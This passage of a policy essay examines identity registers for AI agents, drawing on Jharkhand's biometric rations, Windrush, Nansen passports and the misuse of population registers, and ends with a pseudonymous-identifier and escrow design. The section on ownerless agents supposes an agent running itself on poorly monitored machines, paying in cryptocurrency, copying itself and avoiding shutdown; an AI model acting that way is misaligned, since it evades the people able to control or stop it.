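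The check failed to reduce theft because it addressed the wrong kind of fraud. A shopkeeper who owes a customer 25 kilos can take a valid fingerprint and hand over 23. The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues had made this point about Jharkhand before the trial's results came out. A verified agent could likewise prove who it works for and then deliver less than it sold.

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a shop had received 1,000 kilos and recorded sales of 800, officials assumed it still had 200 and sent 200 less. Losses fell sharply. But many shopkeepers no longer had that grain, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. About a fifth of the government's saving came out of households' rations in the areas that got the machines first, and about a third elsewhere. The state dropped the policy within months. Over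 the whole period, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze and co-authors, argues that the researchers' public summaries of these findings were misleading, and that such a short-lived episode doesn't much alter a diagnosis of "pain without gain". The disagreement is mostly about how much credit the second stage deserves. The trial found costs and no reduction in theft from the fingerprint check alone, which is close to what Drèze had said.

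Biometric checks don't always turn out this way. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar compare Jharkhand with their earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh, where the state used biometric smartcards to pay pensions and wages on a public works scheme. Theft fell there, and the researchers found no sign that people lost payments. One important difference is that Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card or whose fingerprints failed. The researchers' first recommendation for such schemes is to build in safeguards.

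### A right to stay and no paper to prove it

The people caught up in Britain's Windrush scandal had less warning than Jharkhand's unlinked households. They had lived lawfully in Britain for decades before anyone asked them to prove it. The scandal is named after the *Empire Windrush*, a ship that brought several hundred Caribbean migrants to England in 1948. Many later arrivals came as children on a parent's passport. The Immigration Act of 1971 let Commonwealth citizens who had already settled stay permanently, but the government gave them no document confirming this and kept no complete list of them.

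Laws passed in 2014 and 2016 then pushed landlords, employers and banks to check people's immigration status. People who had worked and paid taxes in Britain since the 1960s lost jobs and homes. Home Office staff often asked for several documents for each year of residence, although the department had destroyed landing cards recording when many of these people arrived. A London hospital told Sylvester Marshall, who had come from Jamaica as a teenager and lived in Britain for 44 years, that his radiotherapy would cost him £54,000. The government later found that it had removed at least 83 members of this group from the country. Wendy Williams, who led the official review, concluded in 2020 that the harm was "foreseeable and avoidable".

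The landlords had little reason to accept tenants whose right to rent was unclear. They risked a fine of up to £3,000 if they let a flat to someone without that right, but rarely paid anything for turning away a lawful tenant who had no passport. Banks would face much the same choice with agents. Accepting a fraudulent agent could cost a bank money and bring in the regulator, while refusing an honest one would perhaps cost it a small fee.

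Agents that were already running when a register opened would be in a similar position to the Windrush generation. A small charity might have answered donors since 2025 using an agent set up by a volunteer who has since left, on a platform that has deleted its early logs. If a bank demanded proof of who had authorised the agent, the charity might have none. Letting the current owner make a fresh declaration would be fairer than asking for the agent's full history. If the deployer or the state holds the missing record, they should have to look for it.

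### Registering at creation or at the door

A government could require people to register every agent when they create it, as parents must register a baby. Or it could require registration only before an agent does something risky, such as opening a bank account. Hadfield and colleagues prefer the second approach and point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Their other examples of risky activities are renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

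The main advantage of compulsory registration at creation is that a record exists before anything goes wrong. It would also give researchers the wide coverage they need for statistics. But a state can enforce it only if somebody notices the creation. Victorian registrars could walk round their districts and ask about births, because neighbours tend to know about a baby, but nobody sees a person download a model and start an agent on a computer at home. The duty would fall mainly on big deployers, which regulators can already find, and on hobbyists who hadn't heard of it. It could also require millions of entries for programs that only sort someone's photographs, depending on the level at which the law made people register agents.

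A rule for banks or cloud companies is easier to enforce, because they have licences or large buildings to lose. Checks on access to computing power are especially useful, since an agent will usually have to rent machines to run thousands of copies of itself. Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems*, would add services for contacting people, such as phone networks and platforms that hire people for small online tasks. An agent can do much more damage if it can persuade people to act for it.

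These checks miss any harm that agents can do without passing through them. An agent can break into a server without opening an account, and may need only a web browser to spread lies about a shop. Someone who owns a powerful computer doesn't need to rent chips. The checks also tend to multiply. If supermarkets, libraries and email providers all required registration, it would become compulsory in practice even if no parliament had voted for it. To avoid that, a law could list the activities that require a registered agent and bar other services from refusing an agent only because it is unregistered.

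Hadfield and colleagues would mostly let the other party in each transaction decide how much identifying information to require, and that party could even ignore the agent's identity. This keeps small transactions easy. But a cautious company may ask for everything because it loses nothing by asking, so someone else also has to set an upper limit.

### Why anyone would carry an ID

If registration is voluntary for most purposes, owners need a reason to register their agents. *IDs for AI Systems* argues that governments, websites and businesses will provide one. Governments want to investigate fraud, websites want to stop abuse, and businesses want to avoid unsafe agents, so all of them have reasons to prefer agents with IDs. They also control things that agents' owners want, so owners will adopt IDs to get access, even if they have no interest in being traceable.

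Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to apply this pressure short of a ban. A website could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send per minute. It could require an ID to use a dedicated connection that is more reliable for agents than clicking through web pages. Or it could let agents with an ID skip the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Large companies could do less business with agents that have no ID, and people's own AI assistants could warn them about such agents.

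Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, as a precedent. Websites adopted it without a central authority forcing them to. Browser makers began warning visitors about sites without it, and Let's Encrypt, a free service, automated the certificates that sites needed. Chan and colleagues would like something similar for people who run their own agents, who might otherwise get locked out or have to go through a deployer.

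The comparison with Let's Encrypt is encouraging for the simplest kind of agent ID, a key that shows a website it is dealing with the same agent as before, but less so for an ID that leads to a responsible person. Let's Encrypt could be free and instant because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds. Confirming that a named person is responsible for an agent takes documents, and sometimes a human to check them. Agent IDs may also be harder to spread, because a handful of browser makers could push the whole web toward encryption, while the services that agents use range from airlines to town halls.

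In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them. Owners gain little from registering until many websites recognise the IDs, but websites have little reason to check for IDs until many owners have registered. A bank or a large marketplace could get registration started by offering an immediate benefit, such as higher payment limits for agents with IDs. Small websites could then accept the same IDs at little extra cost.

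Incentives have much less effect on people who run freely downloadable models. No deployer attaches an ID to their agents, and they can remove any software that would add one. A fraudster may gain more from staying anonymous than from skipping a few puzzles. Slowing down agents without IDs doesn't affect agents that pass for their owners. Fraudsters could also borrow an ID, or have a registered agent buy the goods and hand them over.

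A British law could require British banks to check agents' IDs, and a foreign deployer would then need to provide them if its customers wanted to use those banks. A deployer with only local customers could ignore the rule. If several large countries demanded incompatible IDs, a big deployer could support them all, but a small one might stop serving some of the countries, leaving customers there with agents that no longer worked. Countries could avoid this by accepting one another's registrations for small transactions and keeping their own checks for large ones.

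### One wrong refusal in a hundred

Even a good check will sometimes refuse a valid agent, because a website has an old copy of its key, for example, or a registry is down. Suppose an agent has to deal with five services to complete a task, and each wrongly refuses valid agents 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one service refuses is:

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

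About 4.9% of tasks fail, or one in twenty. In a country of 1.3 million people who each set their agent one such task a day, that would mean about 64,000 failures daily. The figure grows quickly with longer tasks and less reliable checks:

| Wrongful refusals per service | 5 services | 10 services | 20 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% of tasks fail | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
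| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

If nine out of ten wrongly refused agents can get through by a second method, such as a message to the owner's phone, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and only 0.5% of five-step tasks fail. The second method has to be separate from the first, because checking the same broken registry twice won't help.

Jharkhand also shows why the assumption of independence matters. Suppose all five services rely on the same register and 1% of valid agents have a faulty entry. Only 1% of tasks then fail, rather than 4.9%, but the failures all fall on the same owners, whose agents can't complete any task that involves these services. An average failure rate would hide this, so services should also report how many owners are refused repeatedly.

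Small firms will find it much harder than large companies to put a refusal right. If a bank starts rejecting a large company's agents, the company will have a contact there. A two-person firm may learn about the problem from angry customers and then spend a week filling in the bank's forms. If fifty services each run their own approval process, the firm has to do this fifty times, while its large competitor can give the work to a department. A shared register could help small developers, provided that services accept it without adding their own tests.

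Many people whose agent is refused can do the job themselves. That may not be possible for a blind person who uses an agent because a housing website doesn't work with a screen reader, or for someone who can't use a keyboard for long or finds official forms impossible to follow. They may also be unable to solve the puzzle that the website gives people without a registered agent. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems for agents can also create friction for people who have to prove they aren't agents. A service that refuses an agent should therefore offer a route that doesn't depend on the customer's eyesight or hands, such as a phone line answered by a person.

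People without state identification could be unable to register an agent. If a registry must tie each agent to a legal person, it will probably ask that person for a passport or identity card, and getting one may require a birth certificate. The World Bank review cites a 2018 estimate of 650 million unregistered people aged 16 or under, the oldest of whom are now in their twenties. Many may never want an AI agent, but if welfare offices start to expect applications through agents, they will need either an agent or a reliable way to apply without one.

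Services could also exclude people because of what they infer about them as owners of agents. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will add information about users to agents' IDs because it seems to predict fraud. If the patterns are misleading, people who have done nothing wrong would lose access. Chan and colleagues compare this to abusive-language detection software that is biased against African American English. Even an accurate prediction about a group may be an unfair reason to refuse one of its members. People can contest a missing entry by producing evidence, but they may never find out that a prediction led to a refusal.

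A rule that shifted some of the burden back to the service could reduce all of these errors. For example, the rule could require a bank that refuses a registered agent to state its reason within a day, finish the task another way and pay a small fixed sum if the refusal was wrong. This would give the bank some reason to fix a faulty check. The sum would have to stay small, because a bank that feared paying thousands might start accepting agents it had good reason to distrust.

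### Agents with nobody behind them

Most unregistered agents have an owner who just hasn't registered them, and an easy way to register late will get many of them registered. The World Bank found that fines for late birth registration fall hardest on families who live far from an office or didn't know the rules. A late fee for agents would probably have a similar effect and give owners of old agents a reason to leave them unregistered.

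An owner can also die. In English law an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it dies, and it makes sense to treat an agent's mandate the same way. But the agent may not be notified of the death, and could go on paying subscriptions until somebody closes the account. The executors take charge of the dead person's property, including any rights in the software. When an English company dissolves, its remaining property generally passes to the Crown. So there is nearly always someone who can legally take over the agent, although they may not know it exists. If the agent register were notified of deaths and company dissolutions, it could warn the deployer. It would need safeguards against wrongly cancelling the agents of people who are still alive.

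The hardest case is an agent that nobody controls. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that such an agent might try to run itself on poorly monitored computers. It would still need a machine and electricity, so a hosting company might identify who was paying. But the payment could come in cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without showing an ID. Hadfield and colleagues warn that tight restrictions on ordinary payments might drive agents towards cryptocurrency, and propose that AI companies train their models not to use it without human approval. Such training would do little to restrain models whose owners can retrain them.

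People have faced a version of this problem. In 1921 the Soviet government took citizenship away from large numbers of Russians who had fled abroad, and many had no passport that another country would accept. The following year Fridtjof Nansen, a Norwegian explorer and the League of Nations' High Commissioner for Refugees, persuaded governments to agree on a common certificate for them. National authorities issued these "Nansen passports", and more than fifty governments eventually recognised them. The League extended the scheme to Armenians in 1924 and later to other groups. About 450,000 people received a Nansen passport.

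The passport gave its holders few rights, but this residual status was clearly better for them than none. At first it didn't entitle them to return to the country that had issued it, which made other countries reluctant to let them in. It gave them no right to work and no embassy to turn to. The novelist Vladimir Nabokov, who had such a passport, wrote bitterly about how officials treated its holders. But it let people apply for visas and travel in search of work, which they could hardly do without papers. It also led to the travel documents that refugees carry today.

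Someone could make a similar case for ownerless software. Officials might give such an agent a provisional number and let it make small payments, but bar it from banks and rented chips. They would then know it existed and could watch what it did. If the only alternative is an agent hiding on a badly run server with a crypto wallet, limited status might look safer.

The case against giving ownerless agents a provisional status is stronger, at least for now. Nansen's certificate met the needs of refugees, who had to live somewhere whether or not they had documents. Present law gives software no such claim, and whoever controls the machine can switch it off. The status would also give owners a reason to abandon their agents. A company whose agent had run up large debts could disown it and leave the creditors to pursue something with a provisional number and no money. Unlike a refugee, who can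 apply only once, a program can also copy itself and apply a million times.

The offer might not attract the agents that worry people most. An agent trying to avoid being switched off has no reason to come forward unless registration protects it, and that protection would make the status dangerous. It would be simpler to treat an ownerless agent as lost property. The hosting company could pause it, keep its records and look for an owner, and a court could appoint somebody to settle any unfinished business. People who believe that AI systems may have interests of their own will find this too hasty. Good evidence of such interests would be a reason to reconsider, but it would not settle who pays for the damage.

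The Nansen passport is a better model for helping people who lack papers to use agents. A refugee agency or community organisation that knows somebody could vouch for them, and a registry could then accept them as a principal with low spending limits. Privacy objections to central identity schemes would still apply, so the registry should record as little about these people as it can. India's Aadhaar had a similar route, which let people without documents enrol through an approved "introducer". By 2015 only about 0.03% of those enrolled had used it. Nearly everybody else enrolled already had identification, and the figure doesn't count people without papers who never enrolled. An agent registry with a vouching route would need to look for those people, as the Victorian registrars did.

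## Keeping the register from being used for surveillance

A register that covers nearly everyone is useful to people who had no part in setting it up, so it can be put to uses its founders didn't intend. This is called function creep. In the United States and Britain, it happened mostly through small decisions that looked sensible at the time.

### The Social Security number

The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings, which determined their pensions. Names couldn't reliably identify workers because too many people shared them, and officials rejected fingerprints because the public associated them with crime. Workers worried about who would see their details, so in June 1937 the Social Security Board issued its first regulation, a promise to keep those details confidential.

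By then, use of the number had begun to spread. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), an official history, describes how state unemployment offices started using it to identify workers and how some employers preferred to hire people who had one. Within months, officials were giving numbers to anyone who applied.

In 1943 a presidential order told federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they created a new system of permanent account numbers. Most were slow to do so until the 1960s, when computers made a ready-made number valuable. The tax authorities adopted it in 1962 and the armed forces in 1969, and in 1970 Congress made banks collect it from their customers. A task force inside the Social Security Administration advised in 1971 against promoting the number as an identifier, and a government report two years later found it unsuitable as a national one. Congress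 still extended its use to blood donors, people getting married and families applying for school lunches. A new order in 2008 made the number optional for new federal systems, but by then nearly every legal resident had one.

Many organisations treated knowing a person's Social Security number as evidence of identity. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer included sample cards in its wallets showing the real number of a secretary at the company. By 1943, 5,755 people were using her number as their own. They did so by mistake, but a thief who learns somebody's number can do it deliberately. As late as 2004, about 42 million Medicare cards displayed the holder's full number.

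The agencies that adopted the Social Security number built their own files and labelled them with it, so they didn't need to open the Social Security files. Anyone who obtained two of the agencies' files could match them. The 1937 promise didn't prevent this because it covered only what workers had told the Board. An agent register could likewise keep its own records secret and still expose people if every shop, bank and clinic filed its dealings with an agent under the same permanent identifier.

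### Britain's identity cards

Britain's National Register of September 1939 had three official purposes: national service, national security and food rationing. Eleven years later, thirty-nine government agencies were using its records, according to Agar's *Identity cards in Britain*.

The official who designed the system, Sylvanus Vivian, had seen people lose or forget their identity cards in the First World War. He concluded that a card needed "parasitic vitality", meaning it should be tied to something people already wanted. People therefore had to show their identity card to renew a ration book, and this time they kept their cards. The same method suited every department that later wanted reliable records. By 1951 people were showing their cards to collect parcels and withdraw savings from the Post Office. That July, the Marquess of Reading told the House of Lords that the London police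 had used the cards to build an index of motorists' past offences, and had stopped only after public criticism. He had also heard that the Ministry of Health wanted doctors to send in lists of their patients with the patients' identity numbers (Hansard, 1951).

On 7 December 1950 Constable Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, the manager of a dry-cleaning firm, on a road in north London and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused. Muckle gave him a form that told him to bring the card to a police station, and Willcock threw it on the pavement (Cohen, 1994, *Rear Window*). Magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment. He appealed, arguing that the wartime emergency was over.

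Seven judges heard the case in June 1951, and Willcock lost. The Act was still in force because the government had never formally declared the emergency over. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, called routine demands for the card "wholly unreasonable". He said using wartime laws in this way "tends to turn law-abiding citizens into law-breakers", according to *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, a summary of the judgment. Within a week a Home Office minister told Parliament that London's police would demand cards only when absolutely necessary (Hansard (1951)).

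A new Conservative government abolished the cards in February 1952. The judgment contributed, but rationing was also winding down and the party had campaigned on removing wartime controls. The National Health Service kept using the numbers to identify patients. The minister expected departments to get much of the same information from national insurance records (Hansard (1952)).

The registration law of the First World War applied "during the continuance of the present war and no longer", so it lapsed automatically. The 1939 Act ended only when ministers chose to end it, and ministers who found the register convenient had little reason to do so. A law creating an agent register would be safer with a fixed expiry date, so that Parliament would have to vote to renew it.

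When civil servants reviewed the register after the Willcock case, one considered what might happen if Britain turned communist or fascist. The official wrote that the register would make it easy to find a particular person, but that it "cannot pick out the Jews or the bourgeoisie". It held no information on religion or class, though it could be used to pick out foreigners and people in a given occupation.

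### The Dutch register under German occupation

When Germany invaded in May 1940, the Netherlands had an unusually complete population register that included religion. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how governments have used population data against the people in it, quotes the Dutch chief statistician praising the system in 1938 for following everyone "from cradle to grave".

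In January 1941 the German administration of the occupied Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. According to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), about 160,800 people registered, and hardly anyone is known to have refused. The Nazis classed 140,000 of those who registered as Jews. Municipal officials copied the answers from the registration forms onto each person's card in the local register and sent the forms to a central inspectorate in The Hague. The inspectorate made a card index of Jews in two copies and gave one to the German office that selected people for deportation.

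Officials also stamped a "J" on these people's identity cards, so any policeman who checked a card could tell that its holder was registered as Jewish. Deportations began in July 1942, and about 102,000 of the 107,000 people deported were murdered (Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-teaching site). About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

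Historians disagree about how much of that difference to attribute to the register. Croes reports that Johan Blom, whose work shaped the debate, thought the nearly complete registration and the hard-to-forge identity cards mattered most. Seltzer and Anderson add that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that almost nobody refused to register in 1941. Croes cites other explanations. Refugees from Germany knew what to expect and may have acted sooner, and some held posts in the Jewish Council and the Westerbork transit camp from which they could delay the deportation of fellow refugees.

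Belgium and France registered Jews too. French police used name and address lists from their own files to arrest almost 13,000 people in the Paris region in July 1942. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compare the three countries in *General Introduction Part II*, written for EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives. They therefore look beyond registration to explain the differences between them. They emphasise that the German police had greater freedom of action in the Netherlands, and they attribute almost a third of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium to the larger part that Dutch police played in arrests. Organised hiding places appeared about eight months later in the Netherlands than in Belgium, when most of the victims had already been deported.

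In *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, Tammes (2009) compared registration with Jewish death rates in 21 countries or areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, and then across Dutch municipalities. Registration by itself had no statistically significant effect in either comparison. Local figures from Croes also show that much else was involved. Under the same national system, 52% of the Jews of Enschede survived, but only 12% of those of Winschoten.

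These results make it hard to argue that the register alone explains the Dutch death rate, but they don't show that it was harmless. A comparison of 21 places can easily miss a moderate effect. The Germans killed an even larger share of Jews in eastern Europe with much less paperwork, which may obscure how many deaths registration added in the west. What happened to a particular family could also depend on whether the police had its address. In Norway, Tammes notes, police arrested more than 500 people using addresses that Jews had been obliged to report. The register probably helped persecutors who already had police to send work faster.

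### Rwanda's identity cards

In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda began registering people as Hutu or Tutsi, categories that had been fairly loose until then. They used the records to favour Tutsis. In 1959 Belgium switched its support to the Hutus and used the same records to favour them instead. Governments after independence kept the register and the identity cards that showed each person's ethnicity.

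By 1994 every commune in Rwanda was sending monthly population figures by ethnicity to the capital, along with lists of people who had been born, died or moved. Seltzer and Anderson write that the organisers of that year's genocide used this information to plan and carry out killings, but add that nobody had yet described the register's role in detail.

During the Rwandan genocide, soldiers and militiamen at roadblocks demanded identity cards and killed people whose cards said Tutsi. But many killers in the countryside knew their victims and didn't need cards to identify them, and some people with Hutu cards died because a militiaman thought they looked Tutsi. The cards were probably most dangerous in towns and on the roads, where people didn't know each other. The register may have done more harm decades earlier, by turning a loose distinction into an official fact about every person.

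### What made the records dangerous

People can search a register only by the fields it contains. After the war, the Dutch government removed religion from its population register for this reason. Leaving out a field is the most reliable safeguard Seltzer and Anderson discuss, because officials cannot later look up information that was never recorded. However, an occupier can order a new registration, as the Germans did with their question about grandparents. It is also hard to predict which fields will become dangerous, since persecutors have sometimes targeted city dwellers or people who could read.

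Leaving out names isn't always enough either. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped it round them up for internment. A published count of agents that handle immigration paperwork, broken down by street, could help authorities find immigrants in a similar way. Statistics about agents should cover areas and groups large enough to prevent this. But minority groups often campaign for more detailed figures, because these can reveal discrimination.

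Keeping records in many places protects people from a government only if some of the holders can refuse to hand them over. The central Dutch card index took months to finish, and the German security police didn't want to wait. They ordered municipalities, province by province, to send lists of their Jewish inhabitants, and the municipalities complied. The Netherlands now deliberately keeps its register decentralised for protection. That would slow down a thief, but a government that can give orders to every municipality could still collect all the records.

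Who can search the records matters as much as where they are stored. Rwandan identity cards showed their most dangerous field, ethnicity, to anyone who saw the card. British cards left out the holder's date of birth, so an official could ask for it and compare the answer with the register. Vivian was proud of this check, and Agar agrees that it worked well. But he also points out that a simple card backed by a detailed register moves power from the citizen to the state, because the citizen no longer controls who sees the details.

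The staff who run a register may suggest harmful uses. Seltzer and Anderson find that the statisticians and registrars in their twentieth-century cases acted more from professional zeal and career ambition than from ideology or fear. J. L. Lentz, who ran the Dutch inspectorate and adapted its system to track Jews and Gypsies, was a respected expert. Rules against misuse therefore have to restrain talented registrars who want to show what the system can do.

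A register is very difficult to destroy in an emergency. Members of the Dutch resistance blew up part of Amsterdam's registry in March 1943, but burned only about 15% of the cards, and the inspectorate in The Hague held duplicates. British aircraft bombed the duplicates in April 1944, months after the last big round-ups, and killed about sixty people in the building. In Athens the retreating Italians did destroy their lists of Jews, but the Germans demanded a new one from Rabbi Elia Barzilai. When he and other community leaders refused, the Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue.

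Copies also survive orders to destroy them. In 1946 the Dutch government had the wartime registration papers destroyed, but many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had sent to the Germans. Some sixty years later, Croes and Tammes used these copies to trace more than 126,000 people. They did so to study who survived, but a hostile researcher could have found the same lists.

### What an agent's activity reveals about its owner

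A register of agents is in practice a register of the people who use them, and people's requests to agents can reveal private information. Flanagan's examples include asking an agent to get round websites that a disability makes hard to use, look for a new contract without current clients finding out, search for affordable housing, or work out whether retirement is possible yet.

An agent's separate requests reveal much more when they are combined. Suppose a man's agent asks a housing site for flats near a dialysis clinic, asks an insurer about long-term sick pay and cancels a gym membership. None of the three companies can be sure what is wrong with him. But if they all record the same agent number and sell their data to the same broker, the broker can make a very good guess. An agent that orders kosher food and never books travel on a Saturday can reveal its owner's religion, even if the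 register has no field for it.

Flanagan worries that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could let them connect a person's activities across different parts of their life. Ordinary web tracking already does some of this, but an agent's instructions can also reveal what its owner is trying to achieve and which decisions they were willing to leave to a machine. The "intent" entry in the agent profile would make those connections especially revealing.

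Some opponents of agent IDs fear that governments would use them for mass control, since most of the world's people don't live in liberal democracies. They argue that to certify an agent as safe, an issuer must inspect its model, stored knowledge and task, which will include the owner's illnesses, travel plans and love life. A government that controls the issuer could search all of this at once. They think only agents that work for businesses and governments should need full IDs. A personal agent would show a user ID and perhaps its model version, and only a court could order it to disclose more.

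The fear is reasonable, but the argument depends on the assumption that the body that registers an agent also has to approve its instructions. A registry that only records who answers for an agent doesn't need to see the agent's instructions. Exempting personal agents would also be hard to enforce. A self-employed translator may use one agent to pay business invoices and book dentist appointments, and a fraudster would call every agent personal. The argument's warning about governments is more convincing. A technical standard written for countries with independent courts will also be available to countries without them, so its protections should depend on judges as little as possible.

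### The workshop's design, step by step

The August 2026 workshop that produced the agent profile also proposed a way to protect the people behind agents. Hadfield and colleagues describe an arrangement that would work roughly like this:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a legal person, its principal.
2. The registry gives the agent a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. This is an identifier that differs for each relying party, so two of them can't match their records by it.
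3. The registry also stores the agent's profile.
4. A shop or bank decides how much to check. It can ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the PPID exists, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile. The agent may have to permit such a query.
5. A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive data in escrow, including the link between the PPID and the principal. If the agent causes harm, it releases all or part of the data after due process of law.

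A baker selling a birthday cake would probably confirm only that the PPID exists, or not check at all. A bank asked to move €50,000 might want to see the authorisation and the principal's name.

Hadfield and colleagues leave open how to compute a PPID. One common way is a keyed hash, a random-looking fingerprint computed from some text and a secret. The registry would feed in the principal's record number and the name of the relying party:

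$$\text{PPID} = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(K,\ \text{record number} \,\|\, \text{relying party}\big)$$

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, $K$ is the registry's secret key, and the two bars mean joining the two pieces of text. Suppose the translator has record number 0048213 and sends an agent to two shops. The results below are shortened and invented.

| Relying party | Text that goes in | PPID the shop receives |
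|---|---|---|
| Baker | 0048213, baker.example | 7f3a-91c4 |
| Shoe shop | 0048213, shoes.example | c20e-5bd8 |

The bakery gets 7f3a-91c4 every time, so it can recognise a returning customer or block one who never pays. The shoe shop gets a different value, and the two shops can't tell from the PPIDs that they share a customer. All the translator's agents would have the same PPID at the bakery. If the bakery needed to tell them apart, the registry could add an agent number to the calculation.

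The secret key is essential because only the registry holds it, so the baker can't calculate the pseudonyms itself. Without the key, the baker could run every record number through the same public hash function, once with its own name and once with the shoe shop's, and build a table matching all the pseudonyms. For a country of 1.3 million people, this would take only 2.6 million calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

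The comparison that Hadfield and colleagues draw with a licence plate is therefore inexact, because a plate shows the same number to everyone. Cameras can track a car across a city without identifying its owner, and anyone who identifies the driver at one point can link that person to the whole journey.

The US Army did something similar with people in the 1880s. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, officials gave each registered Native American a numbered brass tag, and the men had to wear theirs at all times. In a memoir that Seltzer and Anderson quote, an officer describes picking out suspected deer poachers by walking along a line of men and reading their tags. A permanent agent number that every website sees would work much more like a brass tag or a licence plate than a PPID would.

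PPIDs make it harder to deal with abuse that crosses several sites, such as the spamming agent Chan and colleagues describe, because each site knows the offender by a different identifier. The sites would have to send their complaints to the registry, which could count how many concerned the same principal and warn or suspend the agent without telling the sites who owns it. This preserves privacy between sites, but the registry has to do more work and collects more information.

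### Matching people without the PPID

Two shops that want to compare customers will often have details that are easier to match than a PPID. If the translator pays both shops with the same card and has both parcels sent to the same flat, the shops can match the card number or the address. An email address or phone number works just as well.

Some payment companies already replace the card number with a different one for each shop. The agent could also create a separate email address for each purchase. A home address is harder to disguise, although a parcel locker helps. These measures protect the translator from the shops, but the payment company would still see both purchases.

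Timing can also give people away. Suppose the agent orders from both shops every Friday, always within two seconds of each other, and that the shoe shop gets 1,000 orders a day from agents, spread evenly over the day. The average number of unrelated orders in the four-second window around the baker's order is:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{86{,}400} \approx 0.046$$

So a stranger's order has about a 5% chance of falling in the window on any one Friday. One coincidence is weak evidence when the shops are comparing thousands of customers. But if the same two PPIDs appear together three Fridays in a row, the shops can be almost certain they belong to one person. The agent could wait a random time between orders, which wouldn't matter for a cake due on Saturday but could mean missing a concert ticket that sells out in a minute.

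PPIDs therefore prevent the easiest kind of matching, which is also how files based on the Social Security number were linked. They do much less to stop companies that are willing to put in more effort. A law could forbid shops from combining data to identify an agent's owner, but customers would rarely find out when a shop broke it.

### A registry that someone breaks into or orders open

The registry can identify the owner behind a PPID much more easily than any shop can. Anyone with its key and its list of principals can run the calculation for every record number until one matches a shop's PPID. Deleting the table of issued PPIDs wouldn't prevent this. An intruder who copied the key and the list could identify the owners behind every PPID that shops had leaked or sold, and nobody could undo that exposure.

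The registry may also learn which shops people's agents visit, because it needs the shop's name to compute the PPID. If the shop then contacts the registry to confirm the PPID, the registry learns when the visit took place. The registry could therefore collect a record of everybody's shopping, even though the system is meant to hide people from shops.

A better version would let the agent create its own PPIDs and prove to the shop, without revealing its record number, that a registered principal stands behind them. Cryptographers know how to build such proofs. The agent would also attach its record number, encrypted so that only the escrow holder could read it. The registry would then not see which shop the agent used or when. The drawback is that the shop's software would be more complex, because it would have to check that the encrypted part contained a genuine record number.

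Dividing the records would limit the damage from a break-in. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that kept people's answers in one file, their names in a second, and the link between them in a "bridge" file in another country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. An agent registry could hold the principals' records while an escrow organisation held the link to the PPIDs. The registry could also split the escrow key into five parts held by different organisations and require any three to open a record, so an intruder would have to break into three of them.

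Splitting the key gives less protection against a government. If all five organisations are in one country, the government can order them all to cooperate, much as the German police ordered the Dutch municipalities. If three parts were held abroad, no domestic order could open a record by itself. But a fraud victim with a valid court order would have to wait for foreign organisations to agree, and foreign governments could also put pressure on those organisations. Opening records after an incident should be slow enough to stop mass searches but not so slow that victims give up.

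The workshop's account of who may open a record isn't entirely clear. Hadfield and colleagues write that the other party to a deal, or a third party, could trace an agent to a legal person by asking the registry "as necessary". They then describe escrow that opens only in response to due process. If the registry gave out names on request, escrow would protect very little, because a curious shop could ask for the name. The registry should confirm to a shop that a principal exists, but release the name only through escrow or with the principal's consent.

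Hadfield and colleagues also say that the design would need no new legislation and could begin with companies adopting existing and proposed standards. That would make it quicker to start, but at first the escrow rules would rest on contracts and existing law on business records. In the United States, investigators can often get such records with a subpoena that no judge has approved, and a contract between the registry and the translator wouldn't stop them.

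### When a later government changes the rules

Legal promises to keep data confidential tend to fail when people need them most. US census law guaranteed confidentiality, but War Powers Acts set that guarantee aside in both world wars. According to Seltzer and Anderson, the director of the Census Bureau was willing to give defence officials confidential information about individual Japanese Americans early in 1942, before Congress had received the second of these bills. A future government could change the rules for an agent register just as quickly, for example by letting the police search it without a court order.

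It is therefore worth separating the protections that depend on mathematics or missing data from those that depend on people obeying the law.

| Protection | Technical or legal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a field out of the register | Technical, since there is nothing to find | A new law adds the field |
| A different PPID for each relying party | Technical | Shops match cards, addresses or timing |
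| Escrow key split among five holders | Technical against intruders, legal against a state that can command three of them | Three holders obey or collude |
| Tiered queries | Mostly legal, since the registry's software enforces the tiers but its operator can change the software | The operator gives some users wider access |
| Due process before opening a record | Legal | A court or parliament lowers the standard |
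| List of permitted uses, with an expiry date | Legal | Parliament adds uses or renews the law without much thought |

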